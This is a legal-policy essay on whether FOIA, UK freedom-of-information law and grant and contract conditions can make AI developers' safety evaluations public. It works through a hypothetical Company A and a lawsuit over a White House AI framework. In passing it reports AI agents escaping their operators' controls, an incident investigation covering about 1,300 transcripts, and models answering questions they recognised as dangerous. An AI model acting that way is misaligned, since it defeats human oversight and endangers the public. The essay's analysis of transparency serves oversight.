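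The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a requester would apply to the department. Company A's biology file would probably be out of reach, because the company made the transcripts and keeps them for its own use. Neither a grant nor a right for the department to inspect the file would change that. The answer could change if the department paid for the tests under a contract that gave it the results.

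British and American law may therefore treat a contractor's data differently. In Britain, a requester can point to a contract under which the contractor keeps the data for the department. In the United States, a requester has to show that the agency closely controlled the data, as in the case about the tapes, unless the contractor is managing the agency's records.

### Company A's files and the institute's files

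Suppose that the institute in Company A's American case is a federal agency. The raw transcripts on the company's own servers are not agency records, because the institute neither created nor obtained them. The grant does not change this, and neither would a clause allowing officials to inspect the transcripts whenever they liked.

A report that Company A emails to the institute is very likely an agency record, because the institute obtained it in the course of its official duties and its staff would normally read and file it. A "confidential" label might help the company claim an exemption, but it would not stop the report from being an agency record. Any transcripts the company attached would also be in the institute's possession. An attachment that nobody opened is a less certain case, though the Justice Department's 1980 advice was to presume strongly that documents in an agency's possession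 are agency records.

Company A might ask the institute to delete the report after 30 days. If the institute did so before anyone requested the report, it would have nothing to release. But federal records law limits which documents officials may destroy, so the institute might not be able to agree.

The institute's own test results are agency records because the institute created them, even though the tests were on Company A's model. However, if the institute's staff test the model through Company A's online service, the full transcripts may exist only in the company's logs.

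A 2023 court decision suggests that the public might not be able to obtain such transcripts under FOIA. The court held that the Interior Department did not have to search for chats sent over Zoom, because it did not control them when the request was made and FOIA did not require it to obtain and store them. The institute could similarly argue that it does not control logs on a company's servers, even though its own staff wrote the questions. That argument would fail if the institute saved the transcripts to its own system as it worked.

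### Viewing without taking copies

Company A could also show the institute its biology file through a portal, a website on the company's own servers where officials can read transcripts but cannot download them. Whether the transcripts become agency records depends on whether an agency "obtains" a document by reading it, which *Forsham* does not settle. Rehnquist held that an unused right of access is not enough, but he declined to say exactly what would be. The Biometric Society's reviewers looked at the raw data without passing them on, but they worked for a contractor, so the Court did not decide what happens when officials read the documents themselves.

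A requester could argue that officials who study a transcript on a portal have used it in their work, and that courts often treat use as the deciding factor in whether something is an agency record. In 2021 the appeals court in Washington held that officials' web browsing histories were not agency records, partly because the agencies had never used them. The institute's staff, by contrast, would be using the transcripts.

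Company A probably has the better argument, because an agency's use of a document helps to show control only if the agency has already created or obtained the document. Rehnquist stressed that FOIA covers records, not "information in the abstract". An official who reads a transcript on a portal gets information, but the record stays on the company's server. Even a temporary copy on the institute's computer might not be an agency record. In 1983 the Washington appeals court held that an agency did not control a mailing list that it had possessed only briefly, under a court order.

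By contrast, a memo that an official writes to colleagues about the transcripts, describing how the model failed a test, is an agency record because the institute created it. The Justice Department's 1980 advice treats notes as personal only if the official made them voluntarily, did not circulate them or let anyone else use them, and was free to throw them away. Notes that the institute requires its testers to make would not qualify as personal.

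The way the institute arranges its access therefore has a large effect on what the public can request, even if officials learn the same things each time:

| How the institute learns about Company A's transcripts | What would probably become an agency record |
|---|---|
| The company emails them | The transcripts |
| Officials read them on a portal and save extracts | The extracts |
| Officials read them on a portal and write a memo | The memo |
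| An outside reviewer reads them at the company and reports to the institute | The reviewer's report |
| The company describes them in a phone call | Any minutes that officials take |

Company A has a good safety reason to prefer a portal, because every extra copy of a dangerous transcript could leak. But the company could also use a portal for transcripts that are merely embarrassing, and a portal lets it limit what the public can request.

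Not having copies would also limit the institute, which could not recheck a surprising result a year later or compare it with the next model's unless the company kept the transcripts and let officials back in. The FDA had a similar problem when it could not produce the diabetes data to back up the study's findings.

The institute could reduce these problems by keeping copies of less sensitive transcripts and using the portal only for the dangerous ones. It could also require its staff to write a detailed memo after each session, covering the test design, the results and any weaknesses they found. The memo would be an agency record even if the transcripts were not.

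Congress could go further and require the institute to collect developers' evaluations. The appeals court in *Forsham* suggested that a document counts as an agency record if the agency had a legal duty to obtain it, even if the agency never did, but the Supreme Court left the question open. Until a court decides it, an institute that neglected this duty could still argue that it had nothing to release.

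## What the government may still withhold

A federal agency must release an evaluation in its records on request unless one of FOIA's nine exemptions applies. Four matter most for safety evaluations. Exemption 1 covers classified information, exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and exemption 5 covers internal government advice. An exemption seldom covers a whole document, and the agency must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

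### Confidential business information after *Argus Leader*

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and other commercial or financial information "obtained from a person" that is "privileged or confidential". From 1974 to 2019, most courts held that ordinary business information officials had demanded was confidential only if its release would probably do substantial harm to the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

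The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food stamps every year. The trial judge ordered the department to release the figures because she thought they would help rival shops only modestly. A grocers' trade association took over the appeal and won, six to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "confidential" ordinarily means private or secret, and that the statute does not mention competitive harm.

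Gorsuch described two conditions that can make information confidential: the owner customarily keeps it private, or at least closely held, and the government has given some assurance that it will stay private. The shops met both conditions, so the Court did not decide whether information loses its protection if the government gave no assurance. Under the Justice Department's guidance to officials, issued later that year, an assurance can be implicit, and information usually stays confidential even if officials gave no sign either way, but it loses protection if they had indicated that they would publish it.

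A developer that restricts access to its transcripts and marks its reports confidential would normally meet this test. The public's interest in the contents makes no difference, because exemption 4 has no public-interest test.

The information must still be commercial. In 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington considered a request for the names of companies that supplied the drug for federal executions. It held that a name is not commercial information merely because publicity would hurt the company's business. Exemption 4 also covers only information "obtained from a person", and courts do not count the federal government as a person. Results that an agency's own staff produce therefore fall outside the exemption, unless they reveal something a company supplied.

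An earlier nuclear safety case involved an arrangement similar to voluntary AI testing. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, investigated mishaps at power plants and gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the Commission keep them private. In 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the Commission withhold the reports, partly because companies might otherwise stop volunteering them. That reasoning would not have covered General Electric's Reed Report, because the Commission had demanded it. Under *Argus Leader*, documents that officials demand get much the same protection, provided the company customarily keeps them private and the government has assured it of privacy.

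### The foreseeable-harm rule

Since 2016, FOIA has also required an agency to show that it "reasonably foresees" harm to an interest that the exemption protects, unless the law prohibits disclosure. Argus Leader made its request before the change, so the justices did not apply the new rule. Lower courts have had to combine that rule with the Argus Leader decision, and they disagree about which interest exemption 4 protects.

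In 2019, Judge William Alsup considered a request for the aircraft maker Sikorsky's plan for using small businesses as subcontractors. He held that the protected interest is confidentiality itself. Release always destroys confidentiality, so on his reading the 2016 rule adds no further requirement. A federal judge in Washington took the opposite view that year in a case about proposals for the border wall. The judge held that the government had to explain how release would harm the submitting company's business and so discourage others from sending similar information.

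The first federal appeals court to rule on the question, in New York, took a view closer to the Washington judge's. Charles Seife, a journalist, had asked the Food and Drug Administration for records behind its disputed approval of a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the court held that exemption 4 protects the drugmaker's commercial or financial interests, so the agency had to show that release would foreseeably harm them. Seife still lost, because the court accepted that competitors could use the withheld details of the clinical trials.

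*Seife* brings back part of the harm test that *Argus Leader* removed. The government can meet this test more easily than the old one, since the harm need not be substantial, but it must still give an explanation for each kind of information. The Washington appeals court also requires harm to be considered separately. In 2024 it sent a dispute over an independent monitor's report on the bank HSBC back to the trial judge, because the judge had found that an exemption applied without asking whether release would cause harm. That case concerned the exemption for bank supervision, but its reasoning applies to the other exemptions that the 2016 rule covers.

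In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold documents but do not require it. The Trade Secrets Act removes most of that choice for confidential business information, because it makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose such information unless the law authorises them to. An offender can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Officials must usually notify a company before releasing its confidential documents, and the company can sue to stop the release.

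An agency can argue that the Trade Secrets Act is a law prohibiting disclosure, so the foreseeable-harm rule does not apply to exemption 4. This argument is rather circular, since the Act permits disclosures that the law authorises, and FOIA requires release when an agency cannot justify withholding. If the argument succeeded, the foreseeable-harm rule that Congress added in 2016 would have almost no effect on business records.

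### Classified information and dangerous detail

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. They could therefore classify the institute's results on how much a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and possibly a company report that the institute holds. They could not use FOIA to classify a file that never left Company A.

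US law has a gap for dangerous information that is not classified. Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington state, asked the Navy for maps showing how far an explosion at its weapons stores would reach. The Navy feared the maps would help an attacker and refused under exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled against the Navy, eight to one, because the maps did not concern personnel. It acknowledged the security concern but said the Navy had other options, such as classifying the maps or asking Congress for a specific exemption.

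Section 38 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 fits this problem better. It exempts information whose release would be likely to endanger anyone's health or safety, subject to a public-interest test. Section 24 allows refusals that national security requires, subject to the same test, and section 43 covers harm to commercial interests. Section 41 covers information given to the government in confidence, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on.

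### Five years of secrecy for research agreements

Companies can get more protection by signing a cooperative research and development agreement with a federal laboratory, in which the two share staff, equipment or data. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the government may not disclose confidential business information that the company provides. The laboratory may also protect the agreement's results from disclosure for up to five years, or longer for some technologies, if they would have been confidential had they come from the company.

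An institute's own test results would normally fall outside exemption 4, because government staff produced them. Under a cooperative agreement, the institute could treat them as though Company A had supplied them, which would protect them for five years. The model would probably be obsolete before the protection ended.

Under 10 U.S.C. 4021, the Defense Department has its own rule for other transaction agreements. FOIA requests cannot force the department to release a company's proposal, or a business plan or technical information that the company submitted in confidence, for five years after the department receives it. The rule covers material submitted in a process that could lead to an award, so it would protect safety results that Company A included in its bid. The wording less clearly covers results that Company A delivered later, while doing the work, and the department might have to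 rely on exemption 4 to withhold those.

### The testing agreements with five developers

The legal form of the American testing agreements therefore affects what the public can request, but the government has revealed little about it. NIST announced its 2024 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding. The announcement described their purpose but did not include the text. Such a memorandum usually records what the parties intend and imposes few enforceable duties, though it may contain an assurance of confidentiality. Axios reports that officials have since renegotiated both deals. It refers to the three newer ones, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, simply as "agreements".

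It is unclear whether any of the five is the kind of cooperative research agreement that allows the extra five years. CAISSI, the federal testing centre, seems to have used that form with Scale AI, which makes tests and training data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* calls their partnership, announced in February 2025, a collaborative research agreement.

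CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations but has published reports on only a handful. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart released joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It later published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone can download those models, so the testers needed no confidential access and had less confidential information to protect.

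The centre has since stopped publishing its research. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story, adds that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director, and the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress its findings to please the industry. CAISI still issues guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, which CAISI developed with two security agencies, for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls.

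The evaluations an agency chooses not to publish are still agency records subject to FOIA. If someone requested one, the government would have to justify withholding it.

### The lawsuit over the White House framework

The best-documented attempt to use FOIA to learn about government AI testing concerns the rules for the tests. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework for reviewing those models before release, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Developers that take part give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access, and selected "trusted partners" can then use the model before the public does. Mondaq's legal summary, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*,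 notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing but that developers may be at a disadvantage if they stay out.

White House officials finished the AI framework at the start of August and kept it private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told reporters that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers had to guess at the thresholds and the trusted partners. A month later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that the framework had no standard for reporting incidents to the public.

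On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent matching requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the participation terms, legal authority and company names for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and industry share information about software vulnerabilities.

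Protect Democracy did not request any developer's test results, so a complete victory would give the public the government's rules but no safety evaluations. It also told the court that it was not seeking classified information, including the benchmarks and thresholds that determine which models the framework covers.

Of the four agencies, only the National Cyber Director's office addressed the substance of the request, replying that limited resources meant it would need more than 20 days, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). On 1 September the nonprofit sued all four and asked for an order to produce the records by the end of the month. It argued that developers release new models every few weeks, so the records would be out of date by the time an ordinary lawsuit ended. Two weeks later it agreed to a narrower list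 covering the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the trusted partners and the legal authority.

On 30 October, the agencies refused to release anything, a decision that The Information also reported. They had found 30 records, 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government relied on exemptions 1, 3 and 5.
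- A seven-page draft of an executive order discusses legal authority. The government relied on exemption 5.
- Another 28 records, mostly emails, tell AI companies which trusted partners may use a model before release. The government relied on exemptions 1, 3 and 4, and stated that the names come from confidential customer lists.

The classification claim is surprising because a White House official apparently described the framework as unclassified in August. The government may have classified it later. The 2009 order on classification allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official. A judge would normally give officials' views on national security a lot of weight, but might ask when and why they classified the framework.

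For exemption 3, the agencies cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects the signs of cyberattacks and the defensive measures that companies share with the government. A list of trusted partners does not obviously fit either description. The exemption 4 claim looks stronger because a customer list is ordinary commercial information, unlike the bare names in the execution-drug case.

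The government cited several privileges under exemption 5. Attorney-client privilege and the protection for officials' deliberations are hard to apply to a finished policy that officials have shared with companies. The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reports that courts treat it as harder to overcome. But in 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely. Protect Democracy could make a similar argument about the AI framework.

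As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these grounds. Because of the September agreement, the judge apparently did not have to decide whether to order faster handling.

The framework's text could still affect later requests for evaluations. According to Axios, officials intended it to include confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, which would help show whether developers have the assurance of privacy that *Argus Leader* discussed. Exemption 4 will be easier to claim if the framework promises secrecy for everything a developer submits, but developers will find it harder to object to published summaries if the framework allows officials to release them.

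### Requests for evaluation records

No court in the United States or Britain appears to have ruled on a request for an AI developer's safety evaluation. However, in March 2025 the magazine New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, through a freedom of information request to his department. The release suggests that officials' conversations with a model can count as information held by the department, which includes the UK AI Security Institute.

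A request for the institute's test transcripts would be harder. The department could cite national security, danger to health and safety, or a developer's commercial interests, but it would have to weigh each of these against the public interest in disclosure. If a developer had supplied the material in confidence, the department could instead rely on section 41. The Act sets no public interest test for that exemption, but courts do consider the public interest when deciding whether disclosure would breach confidence. The requester could appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal, neither of which the department controls.

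American cases on similar records have had mixed results. Seife did not get the clinical trial details, and the nuclear industry's voluntary safety reports stayed private. In the HSBC case, the government only had to justify its refusal again. In all three cases, a company, or an outsider working inside one, had prepared the documents. A request for CAISSI's own findings would be a better test, because exemption 4 does not cover work that government staff produce.

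### Company A's report to the institute

Suppose Company A emails the institute a 60-page report on an unreleased model. Ten pages explain how its staff prompted and retrained the model to bring out its biology skills. Forty pages are transcripts, some of which include steps for making a pathogen. The last ten pages conclude that the model gives a novice significant help with two of the nine stages of the process, and that the company will add a filter before release.

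The ten pages on methods are the easiest to withhold. Company A keeps them private, and a competitor could copy them to improve its own tests or models. Exemption 4 applies even if a court adopts the reasoning in *Seife*, and the Trade Secrets Act would stop officials from releasing the pages voluntarily.

The transcripts would probably stay private as well. The main danger in publishing them is that someone might use them to make a weapon, but exemption 4 protects Company A's business. Under Alsup's approach, it is enough that the company keeps the transcripts private. Under *Seife*, the institute would have to explain how release would hurt Company A commercially, perhaps because competitors could learn from its tests. Classification would protect the dangerous passages more directly.

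A requester has the best chance of obtaining the conclusions. If Company A has published similar conclusions about its earlier models, it will struggle to claim that it customarily keeps them private. If it has always kept them private, exemption 4 may apply, and a judge would have to decide whether bad publicity counts as harm. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., interpreted competitive harm under the old test as harm from rivals using the information, not harm from angry customers. No appeals court has settled whether that limit also applies under the 2016 rule.

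The institute's own results, from its tests of Company A's model, follow a different pattern:

| Type of information | Company A's report | The institute's own results |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets and methods | Exempt | Exempt if they reveal what Company A supplied |
| Dangerous detail | Probably exempt | Exempt if properly classified, or if another statute protects it |
| Plain conclusions | Uncertain, and depends on what Company A usually publishes | Probably open, unless classified or protected by a research agreement |

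The institute could try to withhold its conclusions under exemption 5. That would protect a draft, or a recommendation on whether to restrict the model, but it usually does not protect factual findings. A cooperative research agreement could keep even the findings private for five years.

The gap that *Milner* exposed is most serious for the institute's own transcripts. If officials do not classify a dangerous transcript, they may have no clear ground for refusing to release it. They could classify more transcripts, but that would also keep independent researchers from checking the work. A statute protecting specific kinds of biological and cyber detail would be narrower, and Congress could make it expire or require officials to publish the conclusions.

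### Whether secrecy gets the government more information

The main argument for confidentiality is that developers will share more. Testing is voluntary, so a company that expects its worst results to be published can send a shorter report or decline the test. This concern was part of the basis for the 1992 nuclear ruling, and it also explains why companies value legal protection when they share information about cyberattacks. Before the 2015 law's protections were due to expire, a senior administration official admitted that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without them, according to Protect Democracy. The official was defending the programme, but the claim is plausible.

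Confidentiality also makes misuse harder and keeps tests useful. Once test questions are public, developers can train a model on them, and a good score then means little. Max Fenkell, who leads Scale AI's work on government policy, told FedScoop that the company held back the data for DualChem, its chemistry test, so that models would not already have seen it.

But DualChem also shows that a tester can publish important findings about safeguards without revealing its questions or any dangerous chemistry. Scale described the test's 600 questions in general terms and reported that about 30 leading models were right about half the time on average, with the best scoring around 67%. It also reported that models usually answered a question even when they recognised that the knowledge could be used for harm.

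The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a much more detailed example. METR and Redwood Research analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and published their findings within about six weeks of the incident. Protect Democracy cites it as evidence that companies and evaluators can inform the public quickly. But OpenAI had agreed to it, so the example does not show what developers would do if they had no control over what others published.

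A summary's reliability depends on who writes it. If Company A writes it, the company can leave out a failed test, and if officials write it, they may be under pressure to soften the findings, as CAISSI's critics fear. Readers without the transcripts cannot easily detect either problem. One compromise would be to let a few independent reviewers see the full file and publish their opinion of the summary.

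FOIA can't require the institute to write such a summary, so its staff would have to choose to do it. If they ended each evaluation with a separate, unclassified page of findings, officials could release that page without redacting a 60-page file. They could also tell developers before testing begins that they will publish the page, which would make it hard for a company to claim later that the findings were confidential. Some developers might then refuse to take part, as a voluntary system allows.

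## Disclosure written into grants, compute awards and contracts

A records request can only produce a document that already exists, but a funder can require the recipient to write and publish a new report as a condition of funding. The condition binds Company A because the company agreed to it, so nobody has to show that the company is part of government or that an agency has a copy of its files.

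The United States once came close to putting a very broad condition of this kind into its research grants to universities and nonprofits.

### The Shelby Amendment

In the late 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was tightening its limits on ozone and fine particles in the air. Industry groups wanted to check one of the studies behind the change, Harvard's Six Cities study, which had found a link between particle pollution and health. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for the study, but the researchers refused to hand over the data because they had promised their subjects confidentiality. An independent group of scientists later reviewed the data, but the review did not satisfy the critics.

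In October 1998 Congress added the Shelby Amendment, named after Senator Richard Shelby, to a large spending law without holding hearings on it. The amendment told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes the rules for federal grants, to make sure that the public could use FOIA to get "all data produced under an award". Those words would have reversed the result in *Forsham* for most research grants.

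OMB did not apply them literally. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Access to Data from Federally Funded Research* describes how the rule narrowed. The first draft, in February 1999, covered only data behind published findings that the government had used to develop "policy or rules". It drew more than 9,000 comments, 55% of them in favour. The second draft, in August, covered only data behind findings used to develop regulations, and drew over 3,000 more comments. The final rule, which took effect in November 1999, covered data behind findings used in "an agency action that has the force and effect of law".

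Business groups were split. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted to see the science behind expensive regulations, while trade associations for drug and semiconductor companies opposed the change, as did the heads of the NIH and the National Science Foundation. OMB said it had tried to balance public access against the needs of research, and that scientists should not have to release data while their research was still under way. Some supporters thought OMB had defied Congress. Shelby called the result narrow but "a good first step".

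Hardly anyone has used the rule. Congress's auditors counted 42 requests in the first three years, all to the NIH and the EPA, and none met the criteria. A later study found only two requests to the EPA between 2002 and 2012, one about lead and one about the chemical perchlorate, and the EPA granted both. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2013 that its information was incomplete, but it found no sign of the large number of requests that scientists had feared or the scrutiny of regulations that supporters had wanted.

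### Company A's evaluations under the final rule

The rule is now 2 CFR 200.315(e), and eCFR's *Intangible property* gives the current wording. The requester writes to the agency that made the grant, and the agency then has to ask the recipient for the data. The recipient must supply them only if four conditions hold:

- They are research data, meaning recorded facts that scientists commonly accept as necessary to validate a finding.
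- They relate to published findings. A finding counts as published if it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, or if an agency publicly cited it while developing a binding action.
- The recipient produced the findings under the federal award.
- The government used the findings in developing an action that has the force of law.

Suppose Company A's $15 million grant comes from a federal agency that has chosen to apply these rules to companies. The biology team's test designs, transcripts and scores are probably research data, since another laboratory would need them to check the team's conclusions. The rules exclude emails between colleagues, draft papers and preliminary analyses, so they would not cover most of the discussion about whether to release a model.

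The publication condition is easy to avoid. AI developers usually describe their safety evaluations in documents on their own websites rather than in peer-reviewed journals. If Company A does the same, its findings count as published only when an agency cites them.

Whether a finding counts as produced under the award depends on which money paid for the work. The grant covers about 83% of the team's budget, and Company A pays the other $3 million. The rule does not specify how to treat a test that both sources paid for. A company that wanted to keep its most worrying results private could run those tests on its own $3 million and use the grant for everything else.

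The last condition is the hardest to meet. Testing by the government's institute and the White House framework for reviewing new models are both voluntary, so a finding that influenced either one would not have influenced anything with the force of law. But if the Commerce Department issued a binding export rule for AI models and cited Company A's finding that its model helps a novice with two of the nine stages of making a pathogen, the public could ask for the data behind that finding.

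Even in that case, Company A could withhold a lot. The definition of research data excludes trade secrets, "commercial information" and "similar information which is protected under law". If "which is protected under law" applies to the whole list, the company would have to show that some law protects the material. If it applies only to "similar information", the company could argue that nearly everything about how its main product behaves is commercial information. FOIA's exemptions would also apply once the agency had the data.

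The 1999 version defined "used" to mean that an agency had publicly and officially cited the findings, but the current section no longer contains that definition. If the findings have appeared in a journal, a requester might now be able to argue that the agency used them by showing from internal documents that officials relied on them without citing them.

Paragraph (d) of the same section attracts less attention but gives the government much more power. It lets the government obtain, reproduce and publish any data produced under a federal award, even if no journal has published the findings and no regulation depends on them. Officials could ask Company A for every transcript the grant paid for. But they don't have to, and under *Forsham* the public can't get the transcripts through FOIA until the government has obtained them.

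These rules may change soon. On 29 May 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies proposed a rewrite of the federal grant rules. A stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September blocked OMB from finishing the rewrite through 11 December 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). OMB was still consulting tribal governments in November. It is unclear whether the rewrite would affect access to data, because the changes listed in Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) are mostly about oversight, costs and payment records.

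### The Interior Department's wider rule

The Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife, puts a much broader condition in its grants. The department's *What are the requirements for availability of data?* (2019, 2 CFR 1402.315) covers data, methods, models, analyses, reports and conclusions "in any medium or form". The recipient must make them available to the department in enough detail for someone to verify them independently. The department may publish them and let others use them for federal purposes, such as an outside evaluation. Its officials must include this language in every funding notice and agreement.

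This section includes only one of the four conditions in the government-wide rule, the link to the award, and has no exclusion for commercial information. If Company A's grant carried this wording, the department could get everything in the biology file that the grant paid for, including tests that the company never published or intended to publish.

Under the Interior rule, recipients owe their data to the department. The public gets the data only if officials publish them or release them under FOIA, where the exemption for confidential business information may apply. The rule's use of the word "models" would also worry an AI developer. The department presumably meant scientific models, such as a simulation of a river, but the literal wording would cover an AI system trained with grant money. A funder that copied this clause for AI research would need to say whether it wanted the trained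 model or only the test results.

### What research and compute programmes ask for

Most programmes that award research money or computing time want scientific results published. Few seem to mention safety evaluations, although many individual agreements are not public and could include terms on them.

The most useful precedent is at the US Energy Department, whose Office of Science lets outside researchers, including companies, use its supercomputers and other facilities. Users pay nothing if they intend to publish their results, and they pay the full cost if they want to keep the results private. This ties free computing time to disclosure, but users largely decide what to write up. A developer that trained a model on a free allocation could publish a paper about its training method and leave out what the model can do in biology.

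Energy Department grants usually require a final technical report as well, which the department posts online unless it contains protected data. This requirement would cover the Genesis Mission awards, but the reports describe the funded projects. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for example, will have to report on its simulated fusion device, and that report is unlikely to include a safety evaluation of an AI model. The department has also signed collaboration agreements with large AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it has published few details of the terms. It is unclear whether the companies must share safety results with the national laboratories. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource mainly supports open research by academics, and it has no well-known requirement to report safety tests either.

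In Britain, the main public research funder requires peer-reviewed articles from its grants to be free to read. Sovereign AI attaches an investor's conditions to its computing time, such as the right of first refusal mentioned earlier, and it is not clear that it asks for safety results.

EU research grants also require open access to articles, and they ask recipients to make data as open as possible and as closed as necessary. The European Commission went further in 2024 with its Large AI Grand Challenge. It gave four companies two million GPU-hours each and expected them to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. Any researcher can test a released model, and the public can learn more from those tests than from a company's own summary. But people who want to misuse the model can get it too, so release would be a poor condition for a system with dangerous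 abilities.

India and Japan both subsidise companies that build large models. The IndiaAI Mission chose several developers in 2025, and Japan's GENIAC programme has paid for computing time since 2024 and encourages recipients to share what they learn with each other. Both countries also have AI safety institutes that could receive test results, but neither subsidy programme is known for requiring recipients to submit them.

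### What federal buyers ask for

US purchasing rules are more specific, though the information goes to officials. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to buy large language models under President Trump's order against "woke AI", and mainly concerns political bias. According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), agencies must at least request the vendor's acceptable-use policy and its model, system or data cards. A system card is a developer's description of a new model, often with a summary of its safety evaluations.

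Agencies may ask for more, including model evaluations, but ExecutiveGov reports that they should avoid making vendors reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights. Most large developers already publish their system cards, so the minimum request gives an agency little information that is not already public. Hickok (2026) also criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

An AI safety condition could borrow the memo's direction that agencies identify which transparency terms are "material to eligibility and payment", which Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains. A vendor that refuses to correct a breach of such a term can lose the contract. If it lied about complying, it could also face a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times what it lost.

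In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) issued its own contract clause for language models, which took effect on 19 October. The clause mostly protects government data. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it applies when the language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data go into or come out of the model. Company A's $100 million contract would meet both conditions.

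Some of the terms are about safety. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated tests of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors, and may suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that the same deadline applies to security incidents involving government data. These notices go to the government, and none of the reported terms requires the contractor to publish anything.

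If Company A loosened its biology filter so that the model answered more questions, it would probably have to tell the government within a week. The seven-day rule covers changes to the model, so it would not obviously apply if the biology team discovered that an unchanged model was more dangerous than previously thought. A clause about safety evaluations would have to cover such discoveries as well as changes.

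The right to test may matter more to the public than the notices do. If the GSA or the buying agency runs its own tests and saves the results, a requester would have a fair chance of getting the conclusions, as with the institute's results.

### Conditions that reach beyond the funded project

There are limits on the conditions a US funder can attach to a grant. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) lists the rules that govern a grant in order of authority, beginning with the statute that created the programme. An agency that wants safety evaluations from its recipients should therefore first check whether that statute supports the requirement.

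The Constitution also limits the conditions that Congress can attach to funding. In 2003 Congress authorised billions of dollars to fight HIV/AIDS abroad, and required organisations receiving the money to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several health charities objected, partly because this would make it harder to work with sex workers. The Supreme Court ruled for the charities, six to two, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013).

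Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that an organisation that dislikes a condition can normally turn down the money. But he distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the funded programme. The government could stop the charities from promoting prostitution with federal funds, but it could not make them adopt its opinion as their own, because they would have to hold to that opinion in their privately funded work too. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the government was simply choosing partners who shared its aims.

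A grant can require its recipient to publish the tests it paid for and stay well within Roberts's limit, since the government is paying for research and can ask to see it. Requiring the recipient to declare that AI companies should slow down would clearly exceed that limit. It is harder to judge a condition on the biology grant that made Company A publish all of its safety evaluations, including privately funded tests of its models' hacking skills.

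Company A would argue that this condition uses a small grant to control what it publishes about the rest of its business. The government would answer that it was asking for facts, whereas the charities in the 2013 case had objected to professing a belief. Both arguments are reasonable, and the 2013 decision does not settle which would win. Requiring the company to report privately to officials would probably be legally safer than requiring it to publish.

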